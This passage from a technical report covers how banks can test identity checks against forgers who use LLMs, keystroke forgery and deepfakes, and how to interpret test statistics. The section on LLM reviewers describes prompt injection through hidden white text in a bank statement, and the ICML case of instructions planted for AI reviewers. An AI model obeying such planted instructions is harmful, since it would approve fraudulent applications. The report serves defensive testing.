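Zeng and Nini saw the same effect with GPT-4o, which rewrote one person's emails, text messages or tweets in the style of others. All six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, although one often gave inconclusive scores. Results varied little across four ways of instructing the model. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations than for texts by other real people. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated, who tended to repeat their favourite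 phrases. LUAR may therefore have been detecting machine-written text as much as a wrong author.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, reached a less reassuring result for formal writing. They tested LLMs on 400 authors and asked a verifier whether each imitation and an original text had the same author. These are the acceptance rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples |
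|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% |
| Blog posts | 10% | 21% |

The verifier accepted 86% of the emails written by an LLM that had seen no samples of the victim's writing and so couldn't know her style. The LLM had received a summary of the original email, and the verifier probably responded to the shared subject matter. Zeng and Nini also used Enron emails but took the content from a different person, which may explain why their imitations failed. In the study by Wang and colleagues, varying the number of samples between two and ten made little difference. If a verifier is sensitive to subject matter, a forger may gain more from knowing what the customer usually writes about than from collecting more of her messages.

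More elaborate attacks succeed more often. In *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025), the attackers rewrote other people's fan fiction in the style of five authors, using four to eight stories by each. The better of two methods for each author fooled the verifier between 35% and 77% of the time. Results for three authors with six stories each covered that whole range, so the choice of victim mattered more than the number of samples. The researchers set the verifier's threshold at its equal error rate, which is more lenient than a bank would want.

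Forgers can also *fine-tune* a model by training it further on the victim's writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that a commercial detector flagged 97% of ordinary LLM imitations of published authors but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Most bank customers haven't published a book, but a stolen mailbox could contain as much text as one. A determined forger could therefore succeed more often than the low success rates of simple attacks suggest, and newer models may also be better imitators.

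### When honest customers write with AI

Since LLMs leave traces, a bank might decide to reject machine-written messages. The best detectors are good at recognising text that an LLM wrote on its own. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two commercial detectors on reviews of scientific papers:

| Reviews | Pangram labels as AI | GPTZero labels as AI |
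|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by an LLM | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a person alone | 0% | 1% |

When the researchers had LLM reviews paraphrased to disguise them, the two products still labelled 93% and 87% of them as AI or mixed.

A detector can wrongly flag honest messages that customers have polished with an LLM. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 20 are forgeries written entirely by an LLM and 5,000 are honest messages polished with one. At Pangram's rates, the detector would catch all or nearly all of the forgeries but also flag about 155 honest customers. The real figures could be worse, because the reviews averaged about 350 words and many messages to a bank are shorter.

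A more sensitive detector might not help much. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared texts from eight LLMs in five subject areas. LLM-generated text differed consistently from human writing, mainly in its more varied and less predictable vocabulary. Text that an LLM had only edited was much harder to distinguish from human writing using the same features.

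Honest AI use also undermines authorship verification. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit LLM drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, until they sounded like their own. The edits moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the edited drafts were still closer to LLM text than to the same person's unaided writing. Each person's edited drafts were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to that person's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited drafts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

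A customer who enrols with her own writing and later starts using an AI assistant may fail the check. If all customers enrol with AI-assisted text, the verifier will have trouble telling them apart.

Writing style can still serve as a warning sign. If a business client has written her own payment instructions for years and one arrives in a different style, the bank has a reason to call her. A matching style, however, doesn't justify releasing the payment. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends combining several verification methods and testing them on deliberately disguised text. It also recommends reporting the degree of AI involvement, with a margin of error, instead of a yes-or-no label.

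### Typing rhythm

*Keystroke dynamics* identifies people by how they type. The software records when a person presses and releases each key, then calculates how long they hold each key and how long they take to get to the next one, often separately for each pair of letters. It compares these times with a stored profile.

The quality of typing data depends on the device. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey, describes two collections from Aalto University in Finland, one of 168,000 people typing on computers and one of 37,370 on mobile devices. The mobile data came through a web page, and many records omit which key was pressed or give the same time for pressing and releasing it. A bank that collects typing data in a browser will probably have the same problem, so it should test the check on its customers' own phones.

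Typing habits can also drift, so a test on the day of enrolment can understate later error rates. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) groups its comparisons by the gap between enrolment and test over eight weeks, using 40 set words that range from plain ones to password-like strings full of symbols. It has about 80,000 genuine comparisons at a gap of one but about 11,400 at the longest gap, so estimates for old profiles will be less precise. A bank's test should likewise report the FNMR by age of profile.

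An LLM isn't needed to forge a typing rhythm, since older and simpler methods can produce one. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, lists four earlier attacks on typing checks:

| What the attacker has | Reported success |
|---|---|
| The victim's typing profile | 20–40% |
| Typing statistics for the general population | About 50% |
| The victim's typing profile (a later attack with synthetic timing) | About 60% |
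| A generative network and partial knowledge of the check | Over 60% |

These rates show that an attacker can succeed about half the time without having recorded the victim. They come from different studies of different systems, so they can't be used to determine which method is best.

Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, attacked a newer kind of check that uses typing rhythm to decide whether a person or an AI composed a text. One version measures how uneven the typing is:

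δ = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between keystrokes and σ is the standard deviation. For intervals of 100, 150, 400 and 110 milliseconds, μ is 190, σ is about 123 and δ is 0.65. A simple program that types at intervals of 50, 55, 60 and 55 milliseconds has a δ of 0.06.

In Condrey's data, 13,000 human sessions scored an average of 0.99 and 5,000 simulated automated sessions scored an average of 0.15. A threshold of 0.27 separated the two groups perfectly. But all 2,000 sessions with forged timing also passed, because the forger had modelled the timing on human typing. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would have rejected 16% of the human sessions and still let through 59% of the forgeries made with a neural network. Five classifiers that combined seven timing features also accepted at least 99.8% of the forged sessions.

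A forger can also have an LLM write the text and then type it by hand, which takes about ten minutes for 500 words. All 34 such sessions from an earlier study passed. This method defeats a check on who composed the text, because a person did type it, but it doesn't by itself defeat an identity check, since the forger's typing rhythm still differs from the victim's.

Forged timing threatens both kinds of check. The forger controls the device that reports the timing, as an attacker does when injecting a selfie. Condrey suggests that timestamps sealed by protected hardware could stop this, but they would not stop someone from copying text by hand.

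Typing rhythm is still useful against crude bots that fill in thousands of forms at a steady speed. It can also add a little evidence at login if the customer has a physical authenticator, which NIST requires alongside any biometric. A bank buying a typing-rhythm check should ask for test results against synthetic timing, because a low error rate among ordinary typists is weak evidence that the check can detect it.

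### Knowledge questions

*Knowledge-based verification* asks for facts the customer should know, such as a former address, the size of a loan or the name of a first pet. It tests whether the person has the information, regardless of how they got it. The packages that Persona found on fraud marketplaces for $12 include the victim's personal details, and social media can supply many others. An LLM with a search engine can look for missing answers, match them to the right person and enter them within the time limit, for many victims at once.

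The usual allowance for forgetful customers helps the forger more than it helps them. Suppose a bank asks four questions with five possible answers each. A genuine customer remembers 95% of the answers, a forger finds 80% in leaked data, and both guess the rest. If the answers are independent, these are their chances of passing:

| | All four correct | At least three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine customer | 85% | 99% |
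| Forger with leaked data | 50% | 88% |
| Stranger who only guesses | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Accepting one wrong answer raises the customer's chance of passing by 14 percentage points and the forger's by 38. The customer is then only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as the forger, so a pass is almost no evidence of identity. These percentages are invented, and in practice the answers aren't independent, because one stolen credit file may contain all of them. If it does, adding more questions from that file would only burden the customer.

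NIST defines a password as a secret that an attacker can't practically guess or discover. A pet's name rarely meets that definition. NIST's authentication rules prohibit services from asking for personal facts like this when a customer chooses a password, and from offering password hints that someone who hasn't logged in can see.

A random code is a better secret for account recovery because a forger can't find it by searching for information about the customer, though he can still steal it or trick her into reading it out. A service can give the customer a list of codes at enrolment to keep in case she loses her phone. NIST requires services to produce these codes with an approved random generator.

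Personal questions can still help at the start of identity proofing, when the service needs to find the right record among those of several people with the same name. A wrong answer can also justify a closer look. To test its questions, the service should give two groups of testers the kind of leaked file a forger could buy, give one group an LLM that can search the web, and count how often each group passes.

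### Help desks and live interviews

A help desk employee can undo every other check by moving an account to an impostor's phone. The impostor can then log in repeatedly with a genuine authenticator, without forging anything. The employee has to judge whether the requester's story, answers and manner are convincing, and an LLM can generate all three from a file of stolen details. In a phone call, the impostor can also use a cloned voice.

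People are poor at spotting such impersonation in writing, even when they know the victim well. Zeng and Nini recount several murder cases in which the killer wrote to the victim's family from the victim's phone. In another case, Jamie Starbuck killed his wife in 2012 and sent emails in her name for almost three years, copying her frequent use of semicolons. Forensic linguists later showed that he used them in a different grammatical role, but a help-desk employee has neither their training nor hundreds of emails to compare. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which readers failed to recognise LLM imitations of individual authors.

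These cases show that impersonation in writing can work for a long time, but the impersonators did their own writing. There is little evidence on how often an LLM would succeed at impersonating a customer to a help desk. Tests of writing style can't establish that rate, because most employees have never seen the customer's writing. Studies of whether LLMs can change people's opinions can't establish it either, because a help-desk employee has a procedure to follow and can refuse.

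Attackers can also pressure the customer by triggering one approval request after another until she accepts one to make them stop, which NIST calls "authentication fatigue." The rules therefore no longer allow a login in which the customer only compares two codes and taps to approve. She has to transfer a code from one device to the other. This makes an accidental approval less likely, but a caller can still talk her into reading out the code, and NIST doesn't count this kind of login as resistant to phishing.

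In the safest procedure, the employee makes no decisions based on the conversation. NIST treats changing the registered phone number as adding a new authenticator, so the same rules apply. It also advises services to check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code by phone, and it doesn't accept email for login codes. A bank could let employees start a reset but not complete it until the customer has entered a recovery code or repeated the identity proofing. It could also notify the customer on every channel it has on file and delay large payments for a day or two.

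Customers who have lost both their phone and their codes need an alternative, such as a branch visit. Otherwise, employees will come under pressure to make exceptions, and forgers will ask for the same exceptions.

Video and chat interviews have a similar weakness, because an attacker can use an LLM to answer even unexpected follow-up questions and a live face swap to appear as someone else. McConvey reports that some vendors now look for AI agents as well as fraud in live conversations. Such a detector may well flag a customer who uses an AI assistant because she is deaf or doesn't speak the bank's language well, so an alarm should lead to another check rather than a refusal.

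A bank can measure the risk with test calls and chats that its staff don't know about in advance. All the testers should have the same file on a consenting "victim", and half of them should also have an LLM to advise them. The bank should report how often each group obtains a reset, along with the share of genuine customers who fail to get one. Comparing the two groups of testers shows how much the LLM adds to what a skilled human impostor could already do.

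### When an LLM reviews the application

Banks can also use an LLM as the reviewer, for example to read a bank statement, compare it with the application form and recommend a decision. The LLM receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably stops it from following instructions in the document. A forger can exploit this by writing instructions for the LLM, an attack called *prompt injection*. The instructions can be invisible to a person, such as white letters on a white page, or written openly in a chat message.

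The organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, used this weakness in 2026 to identify reviewers who had passed the job to an AI. According to Saha and colleagues, the organisers hid white text in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any LLM that read the file to include a secret marker in its review. A forger could hide instructions in a bank statement in the same way.

The ICML example shows the method is practical, but not how often hidden text would change an identity decision. That rate depends on the model, the bank's instructions and the wording of the attack, so a bank has to measure it on its own system.

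The laboratory should submit each forged application twice, once with the hidden text and once without it (the clean version). Suppose the reviewer refuses 190 of 200 clean versions, but accepts 26 of those 190 when the hidden text is added. The apparent success rate is 26/190, or about 14%. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so the laboratory should submit the clean versions a second time. If four of the 190 pass this time, about two of the 14 percentage points are due to chance.

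An LLM can be bad at judging who wrote a text even when nobody attacks it. Sawant asked one whether the same person could have written two blog posts. It answered yes for 30% of posts that were by the same blogger and for 36% of posts produced by one imitation method, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Sawant asked the model three times to list the distinctive features of a blogger's style, the lists had little in common. A bank shouldn't use such a model to decide whether a customer wrote a message.

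Several defences limit the damage from prompt injection:

- The service can compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page and refuse files where they differ. This does nothing against instructions in plain sight.
- The LLM can fill in a fixed form with names, dates and amounts, while ordinary software checks them against official records and makes the decision. A forged amount can still get into the form, but a sentence telling the LLM to approve the application has nowhere to go.
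- The bank can withhold the power to approve an application or reset an account from any LLM that reads the applicant's material.

The last two defences probably offer the most protection, because they still work when the LLM follows the forger's instruction. The laboratory should test each defence with attacks written by someone who knows how it works, and count how many legitimate files it blocks.

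### What a test of text checks should hold fixed

There seems to be no accepted standard for testing text checks that would correspond to ISO/IEC's standard for liveness detection. The experiments on writing style show how much depends on the set-up: the verifiers accepted anything from none of the imitations to 97% of them. Two products can be compared fairly only if the laboratory keeps these conditions the same:

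| Condition | What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | How many of the victim's texts the forger has, and whether the bank holds the same ones | Copied sentences can pass, and the bank can find them only in texts it has |
| Length | The number of words or keystrokes in each attempt | Short texts contain less evidence |
| Subject | The same subjects for genuine texts, strangers' texts and imitations | A verifier can mistake a shared subject for a shared author |
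| Attacker | Simple instructions, fine-tuning and synthetic typing, each tested separately | A result for one says little about the others |
| Honest AI use | Separate groups who write alone, polish with an LLM and edit an LLM's draft | Each group can have a different rejection rate |
| Time | The gap between enrolment and test | Writing tools and typing habits change |
| Tries | The number of attempts, and what the forger learns from each | A low success rate grows with repetition |

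Tests of writing-style checks need to take particular care over the number of tries a forger gets. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, 2.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's imitations passed overall. If every text had the same independent chance, a forger who submitted 20 texts would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. But texts aimed at the same victim aren't independent, because some people are much easier to imitate than others. The laboratory should therefore also report how many victims the forger impersonated at least once.

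Limiting the number of messages a forger can send doesn't fully solve this. LUAR and several similar networks are free to download, so a forger can score many drafts in private and send only the best. The test should therefore include an attacker who selects drafts with a public verifier, and it should count a draft as a try only if it reaches the bank.

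## Working out what the test numbers prove

If a laboratory runs 42 attacks against a face check and none succeed, the check may still let some attacks through. A check that lets through 5% of attacks would stop all 42 about 12% of the time. What the result proves depends on the number of attacks, how much they differed, and how many tries a real forger gets.

### How many attempts a claim needs

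If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

NIST's limit for fakes shown to the camera is a 7% success rate. If the true rate were 7%, the chance that all 42 attacks in a test fail would be 4.7%, and at higher rates it would be lower still. A laboratory that sees 42 attacks all fail can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7%. With 41 attacks the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% allowed for that claim.

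For small error rates there is a shortcut, which *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, calls the Rule of 3. After n attempts without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. Supporting NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match. Every error raises the number needed:

| Errors seen | Attacks needed for "below 7%" | Comparisons needed for "below 1 in 10,000" |
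|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 66 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | 88 | About 63,000 |
| 5 | 148 | About 105,000 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of attacks before it starts testing. If it keeps adding attacks until the result is good enough, a weak product gets many chances to pass.

Certification rules can be more lenient than this table. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each attack species, and a remote face check passes on that species if no more than 10 succeed. This keeps the observed success rate below 7% but doesn't account for chance. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is 7%, the product passes about 52% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, it still passes about 11% of the time. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance. A buyer who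 wants to know how far below the limit a product scored has to ask the vendor for the counts, because the laboratory may not give its report to outsiders.

Estimating an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Under the Rule of 30 in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a laboratory must observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. With 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

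A laboratory can get about 30,000 comparisons from 245 people by comparing everyone with everyone else, which gives 29,890 pairs. At its lower level for remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance requires only 25 people, or 300 pairs, which is enough to test a limit of 1 in 100. The vendor then has to support 1 in 10,000 with its own data. A buyer should ask which of the two figures the laboratory measured.

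ISO (2024) has published methods for estimating false match rates from small samples by extrapolating with extreme-value statistics. This costs less than a large test, but the estimate is reliable only if the scores follow the assumed curve beyond the range of the data. Larger samples of strangers also don't measure how well a system resists forgers. ISO's general standard for biometric performance tests (ISO, 2021) excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system.

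### Why repeated tries count for less

The 150 attempts in a FIDO test target 15 people, ten times each. If one person's mask fails the first time, it will probably fail the next nine times too. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that ten samples from each of 100 people don't give the same certainty as one sample from each of 1,000.

A common approximation for the number of independent attempts that a test is worth is

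effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). For 150 attempts on 15 people with no successes:

| Correlation ρ | Effective attempts | Highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 18.1% |

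Even if no attack succeeds, the test may therefore not support a claim of "below 7%". A laboratory that sees no successes can't estimate ρ from that test, so it has to use a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one. Testing more people is usually better than testing the same people more often.

When there are some errors, *bootstrapping* can account for the correlation. For false matches, a computer draws 245 people at random from the 245 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from their comparisons and recalculates the error rate. FIDO laboratories repeat this at least 1,000 times and require 80% of the results to be below the limit. In a FIDO simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a matcher could make up to 23 false matches and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, or up to 17 if 95% of the results had to be below it. The simulation scattered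 the errors at random, so fewer would be acceptable if a handful of people caused most of them. Bootstrapping doesn't work when there are no errors, because every redrawn sample would have none too.

Attacks made with the same tool are also related. A thousand videos from one face-swap program give a precise result for that program but are little evidence about other programs. If a laboratory tests 14 species and none gets through, up to 19% of all species could still defeat the product, even if the laboratory had picked the 14 at random. To support a claim that fewer than 7% of generators work, a laboratory would have to test 42 generators chosen at random and find that none succeeds, and nobody has a complete list to choose from.

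Tests also need to include several phone models. Howard and colleagues estimated how much the share of genuine users rejected by a typical liveness detector varies between phone models. One standard deviation either side of the average covered a range from 0.5% to 3.9%, almost as wide as the variation between vendors. The estimate is rough because they used only three phone models, but a test on a single model, however large, would have missed this variation.

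### Reporting the worst attack species

Suppose a laboratory tests two products with 20 species and makes 50 attempts with each:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes for each of 19 species | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Successes for the other species | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Average success rate | 5% | 6% |
| Worst species | 100% | 6% |

Product A has the better average but fails completely on one species, like the first system in ISO/IEC's ten-species example. Once forgers share the species that works, the average rate no longer reflects the attacks the bank receives. The laboratory should therefore report the count for each species and base the pass mark on the species with the worst result.

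FIDO's rules for remote face checks set two limits. No single species may succeed in more than 7% of attempts, and all 14 together may succeed no more than 84 times in 2,100 attempts, or 4%. Product A would exceed the limit for single species, and Product B would exceed the overall limit.

The worst of many results is partly bad luck. If all 20 species have a true success rate of 3%, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them succeeds four or more times in 50 attempts, an observed rate of 8% or higher. The laboratory should test the worst species again with new fakes and a larger sample, and publish both results. The rule for retesting should be set in advance so that a vendor can't keep asking for retests until the product passes.

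Results for genuine users also need splitting up, for example by phone. One liveness detector in the study by Howard and colleagues rejected 5% of iPhone users in low light, 1% of Pixel users and no Samsung users. Its average of 2% would have met the study's 3% benchmark, but its iPhone result did not.

### What retries do to an error rate

Most services let people try again. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly for a forger whose fakes work 7% of the time, and stays low for a stranger who matches one time in 10,000:

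| Tries | Forger with a new fake each time | Stranger using their own face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1% |

The FIDO Alliance limits remote face verification to five tries. For logins, NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate attack detection. The system must then wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, up to a total of 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection. These limits work well against strangers. Against a forger with varied fakes, the required physical authenticator is the main protection, because the delays before the last 90 of 100 tries add only 45 minutes at the minimum. NIST lets agencies set lower limits, and a bank would be wise to do so.

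Real tries are rarely independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. If fakes succeed 7% of the time because the product always accepts them for 7% of victims and never for the others, ten tries against one victim still have only a 7% chance of success. But a forger who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows. If the chance of success starts at 7% and rises by two percentage points with each try, the forger has an 83% chance of getting in within ten tries. A forger who shows Product A one fake of each species is certain to get in within 20 tries, whereas the formula for independent tries gives 64% when applied to Product A's average rate.

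The laboratory should directly measure how often attackers succeed when they can retry. For each victim, an attacker gets as many tries as the service allows and may change the fake after each refusal. The laboratory then reports the share of victims impersonated at least once. It should also measure the share of genuine users accepted within the allowed tries, because a retry helps someone who blinked but not someone whose phone has a poor camera.

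### Combining the checks

If 90% of honest applicants pass the document check, 97% the liveness check and 99% the face match, and the errors are independent, the share who pass all three is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.86

About one honest applicant in seven fails at least one of the three checks. Correlation between the failures hardly changes this. If the same people fail all three checks, perhaps because of a bad camera, 90% of honest applicants pass, and if no one fails more than one check, 86% do.

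Real systems can do much worse. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that only 5% of the more than 3,000 combinations tested by DHS accepted at least 90% of legitimate users. SAIC also cites a US General Services Administration study of five complete systems, in which the median system accepted 85% of legitimate users.

Correlation between the checks' failures matters far more for attacks. Suppose 10% of forged documents pass the document check, and 7% of fake faces pass both the liveness check and the match. (The 7% is an IAPAR, which already includes the match, so multiplying it by the matcher's error rate would count the match twice.) If the checks fail independently, 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7% of complete attacks succeed. If every forger who passes the face check also passes the document check, 7% succeed, ten times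 as many.

Independence is a poor assumption because some forgers are better than others. In this invented example, the averages are still 10% and 7%:

| | Share of forgers | Pass the document check | Pass the face check | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10% | 55% | 52% | 28.6% |
| Crude | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 7% | 3.0% |

The true rate is about four times the product of the averages, even though the checks are independent within each group. A shared weakness has a similar effect. If one modified phone can inject both the document and the selfie, a forger has to get past the device check only once.

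The bank should therefore commission some complete attacks, in which the same forger submits a matching document and face through the finished app. Multiplying component results is still useful for estimating how many honest users will fail, but it underestimates how many attacks will succeed.

### How a fallback can undo the rest

A service that refuses one honest applicant in seven needs another way to let them in, and forgers can use it too. If a share a of attacks passes the automated checks, and a share f of the remaining attacks passes the fallback, the total is

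a + (1 − a)f

Suppose the automated checks accept 86% of honest people and 0.7% of attacks. A clerk then reviews everyone they refused, accepting 95% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers. Together, the checks and the clerk accept over 99% of honest people, but also 5.7% of attacks. Improving the automated checks until they accept 0.1% of attacks would lower that total only to 5.1%. The bank would do more good by spending its money on the clerk's training and tools.

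The clerk also sees a higher share of forgers than the applicant pool contains. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are forgers, about 1,340 honest applicants and 99 forgers end up in the review queue, so forgers make up about 7% of the queue, compared with 1% of all applicants. Temoshok and colleagues require the service to record the reason, the evidence and the decision when a trusted referee reviews a case. A laboratory can use those records to see which cases reach the referees, then send its own test forgers through the same route.

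Account recovery has the same effect on logins. If a forger has a 0.01% chance of passing the login but a 2% chance of persuading the help desk to reset the account, the account is only about as secure as the help desk's reset process. Limiting failed attempts can also help the forger. After the final limit, NIST requires the service to disable the biometric and offer another factor that the customer has already set up. If that factor is weaker, a forger can fail the biometric check on purpose to reach it.

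### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. For example, a detector might miss 7% of attacks and wrongly flag 3% of genuine users. In 10,000 sessions with 100 attacks, it would catch 93 attacks and flag 297 of the 9,900 genuine users, so only 93 of its 390 alarms (24%) would be real.

The answer depends on how common attacks are:

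| Attacks in 10,000 sessions | Attacks caught | Genuine users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 300 | 3% |
| 100 | 93 | 297 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 270 | 78% |

Many tests use equal numbers of attacks and genuine attempts. With 100 of each, the same detector would catch 93 attacks and wrongly flag three genuine attempts, so 97% of its alarms would be correct. That percentage depends on the test's equal mix, so it should not be used to forecast what share of a bank's alarms will be correct.

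According to Biometric Update, a fundamental challenge for identity verification is the assumption that rejected applicants are fraudsters. In this example, a bank that counts every rejection as prevented fraud would report 390 cases when it had stopped 93. It might also treat 297 honest people as suspects.

Alarms are a weak basis for estimating how much fraud there is, too. If a share A of sessions raises an alarm, the detector catches a share D of attacks and it flags a share F of genuine users, the share of attacks is

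(A − F) / (D − F)

With A = 3.9%, F = 3% and D = 93%, the formula gives the correct 1%. But if the detector really flags 3.5% of genuine users, the same alarm rate means that only about 0.45% of sessions are attacks. When attacks are rare, an error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can more than halve the estimate.

The bank can run a second check on everyone the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag about 86 of the 93 attacks and nine of the 297 genuine users. If the bank refuses only users flagged by both checks, it turns away far fewer genuine users but misses about 14 attacks instead of seven.

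### Held-out generators and sequestered data

All of these calculations hold only if the test attacks resemble future ones. In the tests of face, document and voice detectors covered in earlier sections, error rates often rose on unfamiliar generators, so a laboratory has to include attacks from generators whose output the developer didn't use in training.

FIDO's attack test doesn't guarantee this. The laboratory gives the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen types of fake well in advance. This makes tests more consistent between laboratories, but it also lets the vendor prepare for the exact types in the test. Four of the eight more difficult types must be tailored to the product's technology, which makes the test harder. For injection attacks, the laboratory only verifies the vendor's documentation of its protections, without attacking the product.

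The genuine samples should also be new to the developer. Howard and colleagues note that developers can train on public collections, so a product tested on the same collections does better than it would on new data. Samples that the laboratory keeps secret to prevent this are called *sequestered* data. FIDO's rules for software-only products give the laboratory exclusive control of the product during the test and forbid the vendor from keeping the test images.

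A secret test becomes less reliable if a vendor can keep submitting new versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true attack success rate of 7% but fail on different fakes. Each version has about a 4% chance of allowing five or fewer successful attacks in 150 independent attempts. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 60%, and the vendor can advertise that version's result. A laboratory can limit the number of submissions, report all of them, and use new data for the final test.

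### A protocol for adaptive attacks

A held-out generator shows how the product copes with an unfamiliar fake, but not with an adaptive attack. One test can cover both if the laboratory separates developing the attack from measuring it:

1. The developer freezes the product and its thresholds, and lists the generators used in training.
2. The laboratory chooses several generators that are not on the list. Variants of a listed generator go in a separate group, since they may leave the same traces.
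3. The laboratory checks that each fake works against a similar system without attack detection. FIDO requires a comparable check for physical fakes, because a badly made mask makes any product look secure.
4. An attack team works against practice accounts with a fixed allowance of time and tries. In one round it sees only what a customer sees, and in another it also gets the developer's documentation.
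5. The team freezes its attacks. The laboratory runs them against new victims, using the service's normal limit on tries.
6. The laboratory reports the results for each generator and each round, next to the results for unmodified fakes and the effort the team spent.

Testing on new victims is important because the team will have kept whatever worked on the practice accounts. If an attack succeeded against 12 of 20 practice victims but only 15 of 60 new ones, the better estimate of its success rate is 25% rather than 60%. Both figures belong in the report, since a forger targeting one victim might also be able to practise on that victim.

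A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. If the final attack fails against all 42 new victims, the laboratory can claim that this attack succeeds less than 7% of the time, but the team may have missed a better one. The laboratory should therefore report, for example, that two specialists found no working attack in 20 days, and give no percentage for adaptive attacks in general.

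The thresholds must stay fixed throughout, as in the face-matching test. FIDO requires the same setting when measuring false matches, false rejections and attacks, so that a vendor can't use a strict setting against fakes and a lenient one for customers.

### Groups large enough to test the 25% limit

Most tests include far too few people to show that a demographic group meets NIST's 25% limit. In NIST's example, the overall FNMR is 0.6%, so the limit for each group is 0.75%.

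Suppose a group's true rate is also 0.6%. The laboratory then needs genuine comparisons from about 19,000 people in that group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.75%. About 400 people would be enough if none of them failed, but the chance of that is only about 9%. For false matches, distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from 0.0125% takes about 1.15 million comparisons. About 1,500 people would supply that many pairs, but each person appears in many pairs, so the real requirement is higher.

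FIDO's optional demographic test avoids the problem by using a fixed limit. The test uses at least 245 people, and the product must wrongly reject less than 6% of each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. FIDO chose 6% because some groups may have only about 50 people, and with so few, a stricter limit would fail too many products by chance. A product that rejects 3% of users overall and 5% of one group would pass, although that group's rate is 67% higher than the overall rate. Passing FIDO's test is therefore no evidence that a product meets NIST's limit.

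Biometric Update mentions earlier research in which only two of five commercial systems gave equitable results across racial and ethnic groups. A laboratory with too few people to test the 25% limit should report each group's error rate with its confidence interval, and classify the result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive. With a few hundred people per group, most results will be inconclusive, and a bank shouldn't accept "no significant difference found" as a pass. The bank can collect more data from its own customers, but NIST requires their participation to be voluntary, and those who volunteer may not be the ones who have trouble with the check.

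## What mathematical robustness guarantees can certify

A laboratory test measures how a product handles the attacks that someone tried. A *robustness certificate*, which is different from the certificate a laboratory issues, is a mathematical bound on a model's errors over a stated set or distribution of inputs. It can cover attacks nobody has tried, if they belong to that set or distribution. Existing bounds for alterations to a given photo or recording cover only tiny changes. For cloned voices, researchers have so far bounded the error rate for one generator at a time.

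### Worst-case and distributional guarantees

A *worst-case* guarantee covers every input in a set. For example, it might state that no change smaller than a given limit will alter the detector's decision on a particular photo. Within that limit, the guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is and however many tries they get.

A *distributional* guarantee covers inputs drawn at random. An example is a guarantee that a detector accepts at most 5% of the clips a certain speech generator produces. An attacker who can tell which clips the detector accepts can submit only those and get in every time, and the guarantee still holds.

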